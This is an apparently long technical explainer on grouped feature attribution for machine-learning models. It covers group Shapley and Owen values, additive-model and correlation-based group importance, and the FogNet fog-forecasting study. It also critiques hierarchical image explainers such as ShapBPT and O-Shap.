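In one experiment, Miroshnikov and colleagues trained two kinds of boosted-tree model on the same 25,000 simulated records. The outcome was 3*x*₂*x*₃ plus a little noise, and *x*₁ was nearly a copy of *x*₂. Both models predicted well. The XGBoost model, which had stronger regularisation, hardly used *x*₁, but the other model relied on it heavily. The two models' predictions typically differed by 0.09. Their marginal scores differed by 0.181 for *x*₁, 0.186 for *x*₂ and 0.051 for *x*₃.

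Because *x*₃ is independent of the other two columns, the inequality limits the typical difference in the pair's group score to about 0.09, half the difference in either column's score. The experiment shows that equally good models can have different scores, but it doesn't measure the effect of the seed because it compares two training programs with different settings.

### Contributions that cancel within a group

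A steady group score can hide large contributions of opposite sign. Let *f* = *x* − *z*, where both columns average 5 and *z* is always close to *x*. For *x* = 8 and *z* = 7.9, the marginal scores are 3 and −2.9, and the group score is 0.1. The group score correctly gives the pair's combined effect on this prediction, but it doesn't show how strongly the model responds to each column.

This matters if the relationship between the columns no longer holds. Suppose *x* counts packets sent and *z* counts packets acknowledged. If a faulty counter reports *z* as 5, the output jumps from 0.1 to 3. The marginal column scores would have shown this sensitivity beforehand, but the conditional scores would not, because they are only about 0.05 each when the correlation is close to 1.

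Miroshnikov and colleagues give a more extreme version, in which the model multiplies the difference by a large number. For example, let *f* = 10(*x* − *z*). Both columns have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, and each contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The predictions are typically around 0.14 in size, while the marginal scores are around 10. If the noise shrinks and the multiplier grows at the right rate, the predictions approach zero while the scores grow without limit.

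Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features*, tested the same kind of cancellation in trained models. A generalized additive model adds up a separate function *fⱼ* of each column, sometimes with extra terms for pairs. The usual importance of a column is the average absolute value of its function. For a group *G*, Bosschieter and colleagues add the functions before taking the absolute value:

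$$I_G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl|\sum_{j\in G}f_j(x_{ij})\Bigr|$$

where *n* is the number of records. The result can't exceed the sum of the members' importances, but it can be smaller than the importance of a single member.

One simulation used a million records with *x* between 0 and 10, and *z* equal to *x* plus a random number between −2 and 2, rescaled to the same range. The label was 1 if *x* was greater than *z* and 0 otherwise. The fitted functions for *x* and *z* were nearly mirror images, and the pair was less important than either column alone. When *x* and *z* were independent, the pair was slightly more important than either column. As the correlation approached 1, the pair's importance fell towards zero.

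The pair nevertheless determines the label completely, and its importance looks low only when compared with its members' individual scores. Bosschieter and colleagues suggest comparing a group's importance with that of all features together, which would give the pair 100%.

### Weak columns in important medical groups

Columns that carry the same signal have the opposite problem. Each looks weak, but the group is important. Bosschieter and colleagues used Explainable Boosting Machines, which train on the columns in turn. By design, these models split a shared signal evenly between highly correlated columns, so no column gains importance from being chosen for the first split. When *z* was an exact copy of *x*, each got half the importance, and the group importance was the sum of the two.

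They found a similar pattern in data from 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents. The model predicted a symptom of depression that combines feelings such as fear, anxiety and sadness, using 154 columns in nine groups. The most important single column was emotional stability, but five of the nine groups were more important than that column. The life events and trauma group ranked first, although only five of its columns were among the top 20. Two methods based on shuffling columns ranked this group second, behind personality traits. A model trained on the top three groups was almost as accurate as one trained on all nine.

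A second model predicted death within 90 days of a hip replacement. Measures of the patient's community, such as income, education and internet access, were together about eight times as important as race, and more important than age and sex combined. Only about 300 of the 105,336 patients (0.3%) died, so the model had few deaths to learn from. The comparison with race also depends on the number of columns. If race shares a signal with several community columns, splitting the credit for it evenly among the columns gives most of the credit to the community group.

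### Other measures of a group's importance

Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, propose BlockCIR, which measures whether a group's columns rise and fall with the model's output. It centres every column and the output, using the midpoint between the lower and upper quartiles. It then multiplies each centred value $\tilde{x}_{ij}$ by the centred output $\tilde{y}_i$ for the same record and computes

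$$\mathrm{CIR}(G)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\sum_i\sum_{j\in G}\tilde{x}_{ij}\tilde{y}_i}{\sum_i\sum_{j\in G}|\tilde{x}_{ij}\tilde{y}_i|}\right)$$

A score of 1 means the columns always move with the output, 0 means they always move against it, and ½ is neutral. The calculation is fast because it needs only one pass over stored inputs and outputs. But since it never runs the model on new inputs, it can't distinguish a column the model uses from a correlated one the model ignores.

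Opposite signs are a bigger problem for BlockCIR than for the additive-model measure. If a dataset contains both *x* and −*x*, and the output is *x*, the columns score 1 and 0 and the group scores ½, the same as a group unrelated to the output. The group score also depends on units, because a column measured in bytes has far more weight than the same column in megabytes.

Sengupta and colleagues report that BlockCIR reduced double counting in correlated gene data while keeping the leading features. They mainly checked agreement between rankings and did not use deletion tests. When they kept only the top eight features, the single-column version of their method averaged 0.62 accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.77 for six other methods.

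*Grouped feature importance and combined features effect plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how much a group helps the model predict correctly. Permutation methods shuffle the group's values between records and measure the increase in error. Refitting methods retrain the model without the group. Shapley-based methods divide the model's performance among the groups. The paper also measures how much a group helps by itself, compared with a model that uses no features. This is useful when two groups carry the same information, because removing either one may barely increase the error even though each helps alone.

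The measures give very different results for the pair in *f* = *x* − *z*. Suppose the outcome is exactly *x* − *z*, the columns have the same distribution, and shuffling keeps each record's *x* and *z* together:

| Measure | Result for the pair |
|---|---|
| Additive-model importance | Much smaller than the importance of *x* or *z* |
| BlockCIR | ½, the neutral score |
| Permutation | Error rises from 0 to twice the outcome's variance |
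| Refitting | Error rises from 0 to the outcome's variance |

A performance measure is therefore better for deciding whether a model needs a group of features. It can't replace an attribution score for a single prediction, because it averages over a dataset and needs the true outcomes.

### Choosing groups by dependence

To find dependent columns, Miroshnikov and colleagues use the maximal information coefficient (MIC). It lays a grid over the scatter plot of two columns and measures how much a point's position along one axis reveals about its position along the other:

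$$\mathrm{MIC}(X,Y)=\sup_{\text{grids}}\frac{I(X,Y)}{\log(\text{number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller})}$$

Here *I* is the mutual information between the point's row and column in the grid. MIC is 0 for independent columns and at most 1. Unlike ordinary correlation, it can detect relationships shaped like curves and circles.

The distance between two columns is 1 − MIC, where MIC is the maximal information coefficient. The clustering algorithm starts with every column in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance. The analyst then picks a threshold, and columns that merged below it form a group. In a test with seven simulated columns, a threshold of 0.7 recovered the three groups that Miroshnikov and colleagues had built in. With ordinary correlation in place of MIC, the same threshold joined only two of the seven columns.

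The threshold can change the scores even if the model stays the same. Suppose columns *a* and *b* are at a distance of 0.2, *b* and *c* at 0.6, and *a* and *c* at 0.9. Column *c* joins the other two at their average distance, 0.75. For the model *f* = *abc* at (1, 1, 1), with missing values set to 0, the group scores are:

| Threshold | Groups | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | *a*; *b*; *c* | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
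| 0.5 | *a* and *b*; *c* | ½, ½ |
| 0.8 | *a*, *b* and *c* | 1 |

The groups also depend on how the algorithm measures the distance between clusters. If it used the closest pair of columns instead of the average, *c* would join at 0.6, and a threshold of 0.7 would put all three columns in one group.

A higher threshold usually leaves less dependence between groups, which makes their scores steadier. It also removes detail, and with only one group, the explanation no longer distinguishes any of the inputs.

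The clustering uses only the data, so no threshold can show how the model uses the columns. In the Lending Club data, a correlation threshold could easily merge age with credit history and hide a difference in importance that stayed the same from model to model. Retraining the model a few times would show which correlated columns swap places in the importance ranking, so the analyst could merge only those.

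Clustering can also separate columns that the model combines. In the earlier example with four hosts, the third and fourth bytes of the address are independent, so their MIC is 0, but a classifier has to combine them. Au and colleagues note that groups based on statistical similarity may not match the meaning of the features. Here, the right group follows from the definition of an IP address.

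## A fog forecasting model explained under three groupings

Unlike the bytes of an IP address, the cells of a weather map have no predefined groups. A patch of warm air can cover a few cells or half the map, so the analyst has to choose a group size. Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, explained one forecasting model with groups of three sizes and got conflicting rankings.

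### FogNet and its 384 maps

The model, FogNet, predicts 24 hours ahead whether fog or mist will reduce visibility at an airport in Port Aransas, on the Texas coast. Its input is a stack of 384 maps, called channels. Each channel shows one variable, usually at one height and one time, on a grid of 32 by 32 cells spaced 12 km apart. Most of the maps come from a numerical weather forecast, and satellites supply the sea temperatures.

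FogNet is a convolutional network, which detects patterns by sliding small filters over its input. Its filters cover neighbouring channels as well as neighbouring cells. In 2,228 test cases, it predicted 37 of 67 fogs and raised 35 false alarms. *FogNet-v2.0*, by Kamangir, Krell and colleagues, describes a successor that uses a vision transformer instead, but the three-grouping experiment used the original network.

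FogNet's designers sorted the channels into five groups by their physical role in fog. Kamangir, Krell and colleagues (2022), in *Importance of 3D convolution and physics*, list the variables:

| Group | Main contents | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Wind near the surface and at 12 heights above it | 108 |
| Turbulence | Turbulence and specific humidity at 12 heights | 96 |
| Temperature profile | Temperature and relative humidity near the surface and at 12 heights | 108 |
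| Vertical motion | Rising or sinking air at 12 heights, surface moisture, predicted visibility | 60 |
| Sea surface | Sea temperature and its differences from air temperature and dew point | 12 |

(Krell and colleagues' diagram gives the vertical-motion group 68 channels, but the total would then be 392.)

Air temperature is usually similar in neighbouring cells, which are 12 km apart, and at adjacent heights and successive times, so these inputs are correlated. Grouping them still leaves some dependence between the five groups. For example, a temperature inversion, in which warmer air lies above cooler air, suppresses turbulence and affects the wind at the surface.

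### Five groups, 384 channels and 6,144 patches

Krell and colleagues scored the five groups, then the 384 single channels, and then square patches within each channel. Each patch measures 8 by 8 cells, or about 96 km across. There are 16 patches per channel and 6,144 in the whole input.

They used five methods:

| Method | Applied to | How it removes values |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | All three groupings | Shuffles them |
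| LossSHAP | Five groups | Replaces them with random values, for every combination of the other groups |
| Retraining | Five groups | Trains a new network without the group |
| SHAP | Five groups | Copies values from other cases |
| PartitionSHAP | Patches | Sets them to a constant |

The first three methods measure how much forecasting skill FogNet loses over the whole test set. SHAP and PartitionSHAP measure the effect on a single forecast. Only permutation importance covers all three groupings, so the main comparison depends on it.

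For PartitionSHAP, Kamangir and colleagues chose to replace removed values with a constant of 0.5, on data scaled from 0 to 1. They also tried blurring the values, but the explanations were inconsistent, possibly because a blurred map of sea temperature looks much like the original.

To compare fine scores with coarse ones, Krell and colleagues added up the absolute permutation scores of the patches in each channel, then added up the channel totals in each group.

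### How the rankings changed

Every group seemed to matter when the features were assessed as whole groups. Kamangir and colleagues had already scored the five groups by how much the Heidke skill score fell, and had rescaled the losses for each method. The Heidke skill score is 0 for random forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. Under permutation, wind ranked highest, the sea surface ranked lowest at about 0.45, and the other three groups scored between 0.65 and 0.85. Under LossSHAP, vertical motion scored about 1.0 and the temperature profile 0.9, while turbulence scored less than 0.1.

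The finer groupings favoured vertical motion and the sea surface. Krell and colleagues list the 15 highest-ranked channels at the latest time step for each of three skill scores. The 45 places divide among the groups as follows:

| Group | Whole channels shuffled | Patches shuffled, then summed |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 14 | 3 |
| Turbulence | 3 | 1 |
| Temperature profile | 3 | 1 |
| Vertical motion | 18 | 35 |
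| Sea surface | 7 | 5 |

Vertical motion has the most places in both columns, and the sea surface has many for a group with only 12 channels. Wind, however, drops from 14 places to 3.

The temperature profile shows the conflict most clearly. When scored as a group, it accounts for about 20% of FogNet's performance in the slides for *The Influence of Feature Aggregation for Explainable AI for High-Dimensional Geoscience Applications* (Krell, Kamangir and colleagues, 2023). Each of five equally important groups would get the same share. Its summed patch scores, however, were close to zero. Someone who saw only the patch scores might conclude that FogNet doesn't need the temperature profile.

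Vertical motion fell instead, from the most important group when Krell and colleagues added up channel or patch scores to the least important when they scored whole groups. This drop is less certain, because LossSHAP ranked vertical motion first in the 2022 study. The two papers also give different visibility thresholds, 1,600 and 6,400 metres, so they may describe differently trained networks.

PartitionSHAP assigned even more importance to the sea-surface channels than permutation did. These channels strongly influenced both successful forecasts and misses. A feature that often pushes FogNet towards wrong forecasts can have a large effect on its output without adding much skill.

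### What the disagreement might mean

Krell and colleagues argue that each grouping tests something different about the model. A patch score measures how much skill FogNet loses when only that patch is scrambled, and a group score measures the loss when all the group's channels are scrambled together. A patch can therefore score low even when its group scores high. Kamangir and colleagues compare this to a photograph of a bird, where changing one pixel of the beak may have no effect but removing the whole beak may change the label.

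Krell and colleagues also suggest that if a group's importance fades as the pieces get smaller, FogNet is using patterns larger than the pieces. This makes sense for the temperature profile, because fog is closely related to inversions but only weakly to the temperature at any single height.

But the vertical motion group is also mostly a vertical profile. Measurements of rising and sinking air at 12 heights and four times make up 48 of its 60 channels, and their importance did not fade. Being a vertical profile is therefore not enough to explain why a group's importance fades. Krell and colleagues' explanation also requires vertical motion at a single height to be informative. That is plausible, since fog usually occurs when the air is rising or sinking only slowly, according to Kamangir and colleagues.

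### Off-data inputs and sampling error

Shuffling creates inputs unlike the real data, such as a winter temperature profile combined with summer winds. Kamangir and colleagues describe shuffling the values within a group, which could turn 108 maps into noise for the wind group but only 12 for the sea surface group. Large groups might then score highly just because shuffling them makes more of the input meaningless.

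Retraining avoids this problem because the new networks never receive scrambled maps. They still lost skill without the temperature profile, so the profile contains information that the other groups can't fully replace. That loss doesn't show how much the original FogNet relies on the profile. Off-data inputs probably don't explain the profile's low patch scores, since FogNet barely reacted to those inputs.

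Sampling error is a bigger problem for the patches. Krell and colleagues ran the patch calculation three times. The maps of important patches had little similarity between runs, but the channel totals stayed in roughly the same order. A map from a single run is therefore unreliable, but the random shuffles probably don't explain the ranking of the groups.

Repeating the shuffles can't correct for the small number of fogs, because every run uses the same 67. The Peirce skill score, one of the three scores that Krell and colleagues used, is the share of fogs predicted minus the share of fog-free cases with a false alarm. Missing one more fog lowers it by 0.015, and a few unusual fogs could affect many patch scores.

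Krell and colleagues added absolute values, so noise alone would tend to make the temperature profile's total too large rather than too small, especially in a group with 1,728 patches.

### The arithmetic of small scores

Correlation can make summed permutation scores fade even if the network doesn't detect any pattern. Suppose a group has *n* identical channels, each with variance *σ*², and a network correctly predicts an outcome by averaging them. Shuffling one channel between cases changes only 1/*n* of the average, so the mean squared error rises by 2*σ*²/*n*². The sum over all channels and the group score are

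$$n\cdot\frac{2\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\sigma^2$$

Two groups with 108 and 12 channels could then have equal group scores even if the smaller group's summed score was nine times the larger one's. If all five of FogNet's groups were equally important and worked this way, the summed scores would rank the sea surface first, vertical motion second and turbulence third, with wind and the temperature profile last. This order is close to the ranking from the patches.

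FogNet's channels are not identical, so the real effect should be weaker, but the experiment can't rule it out. *The Influence of Grouping Spatio-Temporal Features on XAI*, another set of slides by Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), acknowledges that removing one patch may leave enough information for the forecast to stay the same. A useful control would shuffle blocks of 12 neighbouring channels from each large group and compare their scores with the sea-surface group's.

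The skill scores add a threshold effect, because FogNet predicts fog only if its output passes 0.8. Suppose the output is 0.9 and scrambling any one of ten channels lowers it by 0.02. No single channel changes the forecast, so each scores zero. Scrambling all ten lowers the output to 0.7, and FogNet misses the fog. This would happen even if the channels' effects were additive.

PartitionSHAP avoids the threshold because it uses FogNet's output directly, and it also ranked few temperature-profile channels highly. But it ranked channels one by one, so it could still miss a group whose influence is spread over 108 channels.

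The low scores also don't fit the simplest way of detecting an inversion, which is to compare the temperatures at two single heights. Suppose the air is 18°C at the surface and 20°C higher up, and the network uses the difference of 2°C. Replacing only the upper temperature with one from a day 10°C colder changes the difference to −8°C. Replacing both temperatures together would usually change it much less. Each channel would therefore tend to get a high score, as in the earlier example *f* = *x* − *z*. Low scores fit better with a network that averages over many cells, heights or times, although it could still compare those averages.

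A different experiment gives better evidence that FogNet uses vertical patterns. Kamangir and colleagues shuffled the order of the channels within the groups and retrained the network. Over ten training runs, the average Heidke skill score was 0.16, compared with 0.50 for the original order. The order would not matter if the network only averaged its channels. But this test changed several groups at once, so it doesn't show that FogNet detects inversions.

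### The cost of comparing groupings

Krell and colleagues recommend comparing several groupings. They say that using three rather than two made them more confident that the differences weren't due to chance or to an inaccurate method. Their slides describe coarser groups as more reliable but less detailed. They also advise treating a high fine-grained score as evidence that the model uses a feature, but not a low score as evidence that it doesn't. For example, high scores near the airport don't prove that FogNet ignores the air offshore.

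Smaller groups require much more computation. With one shuffle per group and the 2,229 test cases that Krell and colleagues report for this test, FogNet makes about 11,000 forecasts for the five groups, 856,000 for the channels and 13.7 million for the patches. One run on the patches took 80 hours. At that speed, scoring every cell separately would take about seven months, and retraining FogNet without each cell in turn would take about 90 years.

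The number of coalitions also makes exact Shapley values practical for only a few groups. *Evaluating the Alignment Between GeoAI Explanations and Domain Knowledge* (2026) groups image channels for the same reason, to limit the computation needed to explain flood maps made from satellite images.

Several rankings are also harder to use than one. A forecaster who saw the temperature profile ranked as important in one chart and almost irrelevant in another would need to know how each method removes values to understand why. Adding the scores from different patch sizes into one map would be simpler, and Krell and colleagues describe earlier work that did this with LIME. They kept the results separate because a combined map doesn't show the patch size at which a feature became important.

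### Benchmarks with known answers

Nobody knows the correct scores for FogNet, so the team turned to artificial problems with known scores. *Using Grouped Features to Improve Explainable AI Results for Atmospheric AI Models*, a poster (Krell, Kamangir and colleagues, 2024), gives a small example in which *x*₂ is always twice *x*₁. As with the earlier models *x*₁ + *x*₂ and 2*x*₁, networks that make the same predictions can have different scores for the individual features, while the pair's score stays the same.

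The full benchmark uses artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 460 ocean cells. A known function transforms the value in each cell and adds up the results, so each cell's correct score is its own term in the sum. The team created nine sets of maps with increasingly strong correlations and trained 360 networks on them, ten for each combination of map set and training size, with sizes ranging from 1,000 to a million examples.

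Stronger correlation did not reduce the average agreement between the explanations and the correct scores, but with small training sets it made the agreement vary much more. Fidelity checks changed little, which suggests that the explanations still described the networks reasonably well and that the networks had learned different functions. With a million examples, the explanations matched the correct scores closely even when correlation was strong.

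Explanations that agreed across the ten networks also tended to be closer to the correct scores. When the correct scores are unknown, disagreement between the explanations of several trained networks could therefore serve as a warning sign, though the evidence comes from only one kind of data and one network design.

Agreement with the correct scores also rose substantially when the team grouped single cells into 2-by-2 patches. But it made almost no difference whether they scored the patches directly with SHAP or added up the scores of their cells.

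That result can't resolve the dispute over FogNet. The benchmark function is a sum of separate terms for each cell, so under the marginal value function, a group's score equals the sum of its cells' scores. The two should also be nearly equal for a network that learned the function well. Testing whether disagreement between groupings reveals the scale of a pattern would require a benchmark function that depends on interactions between cells, such as one that responds to an inversion, and preferably a convolutional network like FogNet.

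## Nested groups in image explanations

Krell and colleagues explained FogNet with groups of three sizes and kept the results separate. A tree of groups combines several sizes in one explanation. The whole image is at the top, each branch divides a region into smaller ones, and the scores of the smaller regions add up to the score of the larger one. SHAP's partition explainer, which produced some of the patch scores for FogNet, works this way.

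### Splitting a score down a tree

The explainer starts with the total change in output, *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), and divides it between the two largest groups. If these are *A* and *B*, the score of *A* is the average of its contribution without *B* and its contribution with *B*:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\bigl[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(A\cup B)-v(B)\bigr]$$

If *A* splits into *A*₁ and *A*₂, the explainer divides *A*'s score between them by the same rule. It does this once with all of *B* missing and once with all of *B* known, then averages the results. It never uses a coalition that contains only part of *B*. The explainer keeps splitting groups until it reaches single features or its limit on model evaluations. If it reaches the limit first, the features in each unsplit group share that group's score equally.

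With a single level of groups, the resulting scores are Owen values. For a column *i* in group *G*, where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of all *K* groups, Sussek and Heindorf give the formula

$$\Omega_i=\sum_{H\subseteq\mathcal{G}\setminus\{G\}}w_H\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}w_S\,\bigl[v(Q_H\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_H\cup S)\bigr]$$

$$w_H=\frac{|H|!\,(K-|H|-1)!}{K!},\qquad w_S=\frac{|S|!\,(|G|-|S|-1)!}{|G|!}$$

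Here *H* is a set of other groups, and *Q_H* contains all their columns. For a fixed *H*, the inner sum is the ordinary Shapley value of *i* in a game among the members of *G*, with the columns in *Q_H* already known. The Shapley values in a game add up to its total, so the inner sums for all members of *G* add up to *v*(*Q_H* ∪ *G*) − *v*(*Q_H*). Weighting these totals by *w_H* and summing over *H* gives the group score of *G*.

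A deeper tree repeats this step at every branch. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the version for two-way splits as a recursion. If *T* splits into *T*₁ and *T*₂, and *i* is in *T*₁, then

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,T_1)$$

where *Q* contains the features already known from other branches. If *T* doesn't split any further, each member gets [*v*(*Q* ∪ *T*) − *v*(*Q*)]/|*T*|.

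Scores at two levels can help with debugging. Sussek and Heindorf explained models of networks that change over time by scoring each event and then dividing that score among the event's features. They found from the feature scores that a commonly used program was extracting the events' timestamps incorrectly.

### One rule, several trees

Suppose Rule 3 outputs 1 only for packets from one source address to one destination address and port. All ten bytes have to match, and the reference packet differs in every byte. Each byte then has a Shapley value of 0.1, so the port's two bytes sum to 0.2. If the two addresses and the port are three separate groups, each group gets a value of 0.333.

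The two addresses belong to the IP header, while the port belongs to the TCP header that follows it. An analyst could therefore put the addresses under one branch and the port under another. Each branch then gets 0.5, and the addresses share their half. Putting the destination address and the port under one branch would be just as reasonable, because together they identify one end of the connection.

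| Structure | Source address | Destination address | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate bytes, summed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Three flat groups | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| IP header (both addresses); port | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Source address; destination (address and port) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A port score of 0.5 therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the tree. The partition explainer does give a group of correlated features the credit they would have had as a group, as SHAP's documentation says, but that credit also depends on how the tree arranges the other features. The documentation adds that for linear models the scores equal ordinary Shapley values, so the choice of tree doesn't matter for those models.

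The partition explainer's trees split in two at every branch, so they can't represent three groups at the same level. Whichever field of Rule 3 branches off first gets 0.5. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* introduces the CoalitionExplainer, which allows any number of branches. In a test with eight housing features, it reproduced the exact Shapley values when the tree was flat and the partition explainer's scores when every split was two-way. The amount of computation at each level grows as 2^*K* for *K* branches, so wide trees are slow to compute.

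### Building the tree from colours

An image has no header specification to suggest a tree, so the partition explainer builds one by repeatedly cutting rectangles in half along their longer side. Separating an object from its background can take many cuts, and the number of model evaluations rises quickly with the number of regions. Fully expanding a balanced tree to 2^*d* regions takes ⅔(4^*d* − 1) evaluations, or 682 for 32 regions and 2,730 for 64. Scoring every pixel of a 224-by-224 image would take about 1.7 billion.

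ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, keeps the Owen calculation but builds a different tree, the binary partition tree, which engineers originally developed for image encoding. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

$$\text{colour range}^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

where all three quantities describe the merged region, and the first adds up the squared ranges of the colour channels. The idea is that pixels of similar colour in a compact region probably have similar scores. The model plays no part in building the tree. Its outputs only determine which regions the method splits further, starting with those that have the highest scores. (The published pseudo-code orders regions by weight alone, which would split them evenly.)

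Rashid and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of data:

- *ImageNet-S50*, photographs with outlined objects, using a convolutional network, two vision transformers and an artificial model (574 to 621 images per test).
- *MS-COCO*, everyday scenes, using an object detector (274 images).
- *CelebA*, faces, using a network that recognises features such as glasses (400 images).
- *MVTec*, hazelnuts with and without defects, using an anomaly detector (280 images).

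They compared it with SHAP's rectangles, LIME and five gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer to highlight the areas that matter most to the prediction. Two of the four measures were insertion and deletion tests. The other two measured intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the highest-scored pixels and the outlined object, divided by the total area they cover.

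ShapBPT generally scored higher than the other methods, and 100 model evaluations were enough to beat most of them. The results were closer for the convolutional network, where SHAP's rectangles did slightly better on the insertion test and Grad-CAM had similar IoU scores.

ShapBPT saves time over the partition explainer only if it needs fewer model evaluations for an equally good result. In a test that varied the number of evaluations from 100 to 2,000, the partition explainer, which uses rectangles, needed far more evaluations than ShapBPT to reach similar scores.

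That test used the artificial model, whose output is the visible share of the object's pixels. Rashid and colleagues call the experiment fully unbiased because the model is linear and its correct explanation is known. But the correct explanation is the object's outline, which a tree based on colour tends to follow. Both trees would also give the same scores if fully expanded, because the model is linear. The test therefore shows that colour regions isolate objects faster, but it does not show that they give better explanations of models that combine parts of an image.

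IoU has a similar bias for real classifiers. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation should highlight the water, but it would get a low IoU. When Rashid and colleagues removed colour from the merging rule, the best IoU over all cut-offs fell by 24%, but it fell by only 4% when they removed the perimeter. The insertion and deletion tests are better evidence of fidelity than IoU because they use the model's own output, although they too create unnatural images, since they replace missing pixels with grey.

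Twenty graduate students also ranked four explanations for each of four images by helpfulness. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and SHAP's rectangles in 6%. ShapBPT's lead over the rectangles was significant (*p* < 0.001), but its lead over Grad-CAM and LIME was not, at the 5% level. The students liked its crisp, uncluttered maps but had no way to tell whether the maps were correct.

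### A consistency rule for segments

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that a tree should also be consistent with the model's labels. They adopt the positive T-property, which states that if the model assigns a region to a category, it must also assign every larger region containing it to that category. For example, if the model recognises a dog from its face alone, it should still recognise a dog in the larger region around the face.

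Rectangles can break this rule because a larger rectangle may add enough background to change the label. SLIC, a common algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position, can also break it, according to Zhou and colleagues.

Their method, O-Shap, first divides the image along detected edges. It then shows the model each segment alone, with the rest of the image masked, and merges neighbouring segments with similar outputs. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that the resulting tree always has the positive T-property, but the proof assumes that the output for a merged region is the average of the outputs for its parts, which isn't generally true of neural networks. Suppose a model labels each wheel of a bicycle "unicycle" on its own, but labels the two wheels together "bicycle". The wheels have similar outputs for "unicycle", so O-Shap could merge them, and the merged region would violate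 the positive T-property.

The property also allows many different trees. Under Rule 3, every part of the packet has an output of 0 by itself, and only the whole packet has an output of 1, so all the trees in the packet example satisfy the property, including those that give the port 0.25 and 0.5. O-Shap's merging rule wouldn't narrow them down either, because all the parts have the same output.

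Zhou and colleagues used five image datasets (brain scans, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet-S50, CelebA and PASCAL VOC 2012) and one table of census records. They compared O-Shap with SHAP, SHAP with rectangles, Gradient SHAP, integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE (which averages over random masks) and h-SHAP, a faster hierarchical method that also uses rectangles. SLIC served as a further comparison for the segments. Their main numerical results are for ImageNet-S50 with a ResNet50 classifier:

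| Measure | SHAP | h-SHAP | Integrated gradients | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU with the object | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.142 | 0.338 |
| Agreement with the object's bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.365 | 0.471 |
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 1.25 | 2.52 |

Higher is better for the first three measures. O-Shap and SHAP were practically tied on the pointing game, which measures how well the scores are concentrated on the object. O-Shap had its clearest lead on IoU, which rewards segments that follow an object's edges. It came behind SHAP and h-SHAP on agreement with a rectangular box. None of these measures tests whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction. Zhou and colleagues list a perturbation test among their measures but report no figures for it.

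The census test has the same limitation. It shows that correlated features get more strongly correlated scores under O-Shap than under SHAP, but a faithful explanation needn't reproduce those correlations, because a model may rely on one of two correlated features and ignore the other.

O-Shap was faster than SHAP for ResNet50, but slower for the smaller ResNet18 (2.36 seconds against 2.00). O-Shap's time barely changed with the size of the network, which suggests that much of it went into work outside the model, such as finding segments. O-Shap was faster on both 32-by-32 and 256-by-256 images, but its time grew tenfold between those sizes, from 0.32 to 3.19 seconds, while SHAP's grew about 2.6-fold, from 1.64 to 4.19. These measurements contradict Zhou and colleagues' claim that SHAP's time grows exponentially with image size while O-Shap's grows much more slowly. The exponential growth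 applies to exact Shapley values, which SHAP only estimates.

Neither study tests the other's tree. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of model evaluations and score them by deleting regions drawn by a third method. It could also include a classifier trained to rely on backgrounds, so that an explanation would no longer score well by following an object's outline.

### The error of single-feature scores

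Both studies divide each image into separate regions and explain an existing model. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts Models*, instead build a model that makes its predictions from groups, and these groups can overlap. They justify this with a theorem about the limits of single-feature scores. For scores *αᵢ* and a set *S* of deleted features, they define the deletion error as

$$\Bigl|\,f(x)-f(x_{\neg S})-\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\Bigr|$$

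where $x_{\neg S}$ is the input with the features in *S* set to zero. The error is zero if the scores of the deleted features add up to the change in the output. The total error adds this up over every possible *S*.

Their example is a product of *d* inputs that all equal 1. For up to 20 inputs, they found the smallest total error that any choice of scores could achieve, and it grew roughly as e^(0.664*d* − 1.159). Rule 3 is such a product, with one input per byte. Deleting any set of bytes changes the output by 1, so the scores in every set would have to add up to 1, which is impossible.

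If each of the ten bytes has the score *a*, deleting *k* of them gives an error of |1 − *ka*|. The total error over all deletions is smallest at *a* = 0.2, where it is 251. The Shapley values of 0.1 give a higher total, 511, partly because they have to add up to 1, while ten scores of 0.2 add up to 2.

For an even number of inputs, the smallest possible total is

$$\binom{d}{d/2}-1$$

which does grow exponentially. But the number of possible deletions grows even faster, so the average error per deletion falls, from 0.25 for 10 inputs to 0.18 for 20. The theorem shows that single-feature scores can't describe every deletion correctly. It doesn't show that a typical deletion becomes harder to predict as inputs are added.

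Interaction between the inputs in the model causes the problem. You et al. attribute it to highly correlated features, but the proof involves no data distribution.

Groups can remove the error completely, but only if they match the interactions in the model. If all ten bytes form one group with a score of 1, and deleting any byte removes the whole score, the error is zero for every deletion. But if the source address, destination address and port are three groups with a score of 0.333 each, deleting the source address changes the output by 1 while removing a score of only 0.333. The theorem therefore doesn't support using header fields, or any other fixed groups, in general.

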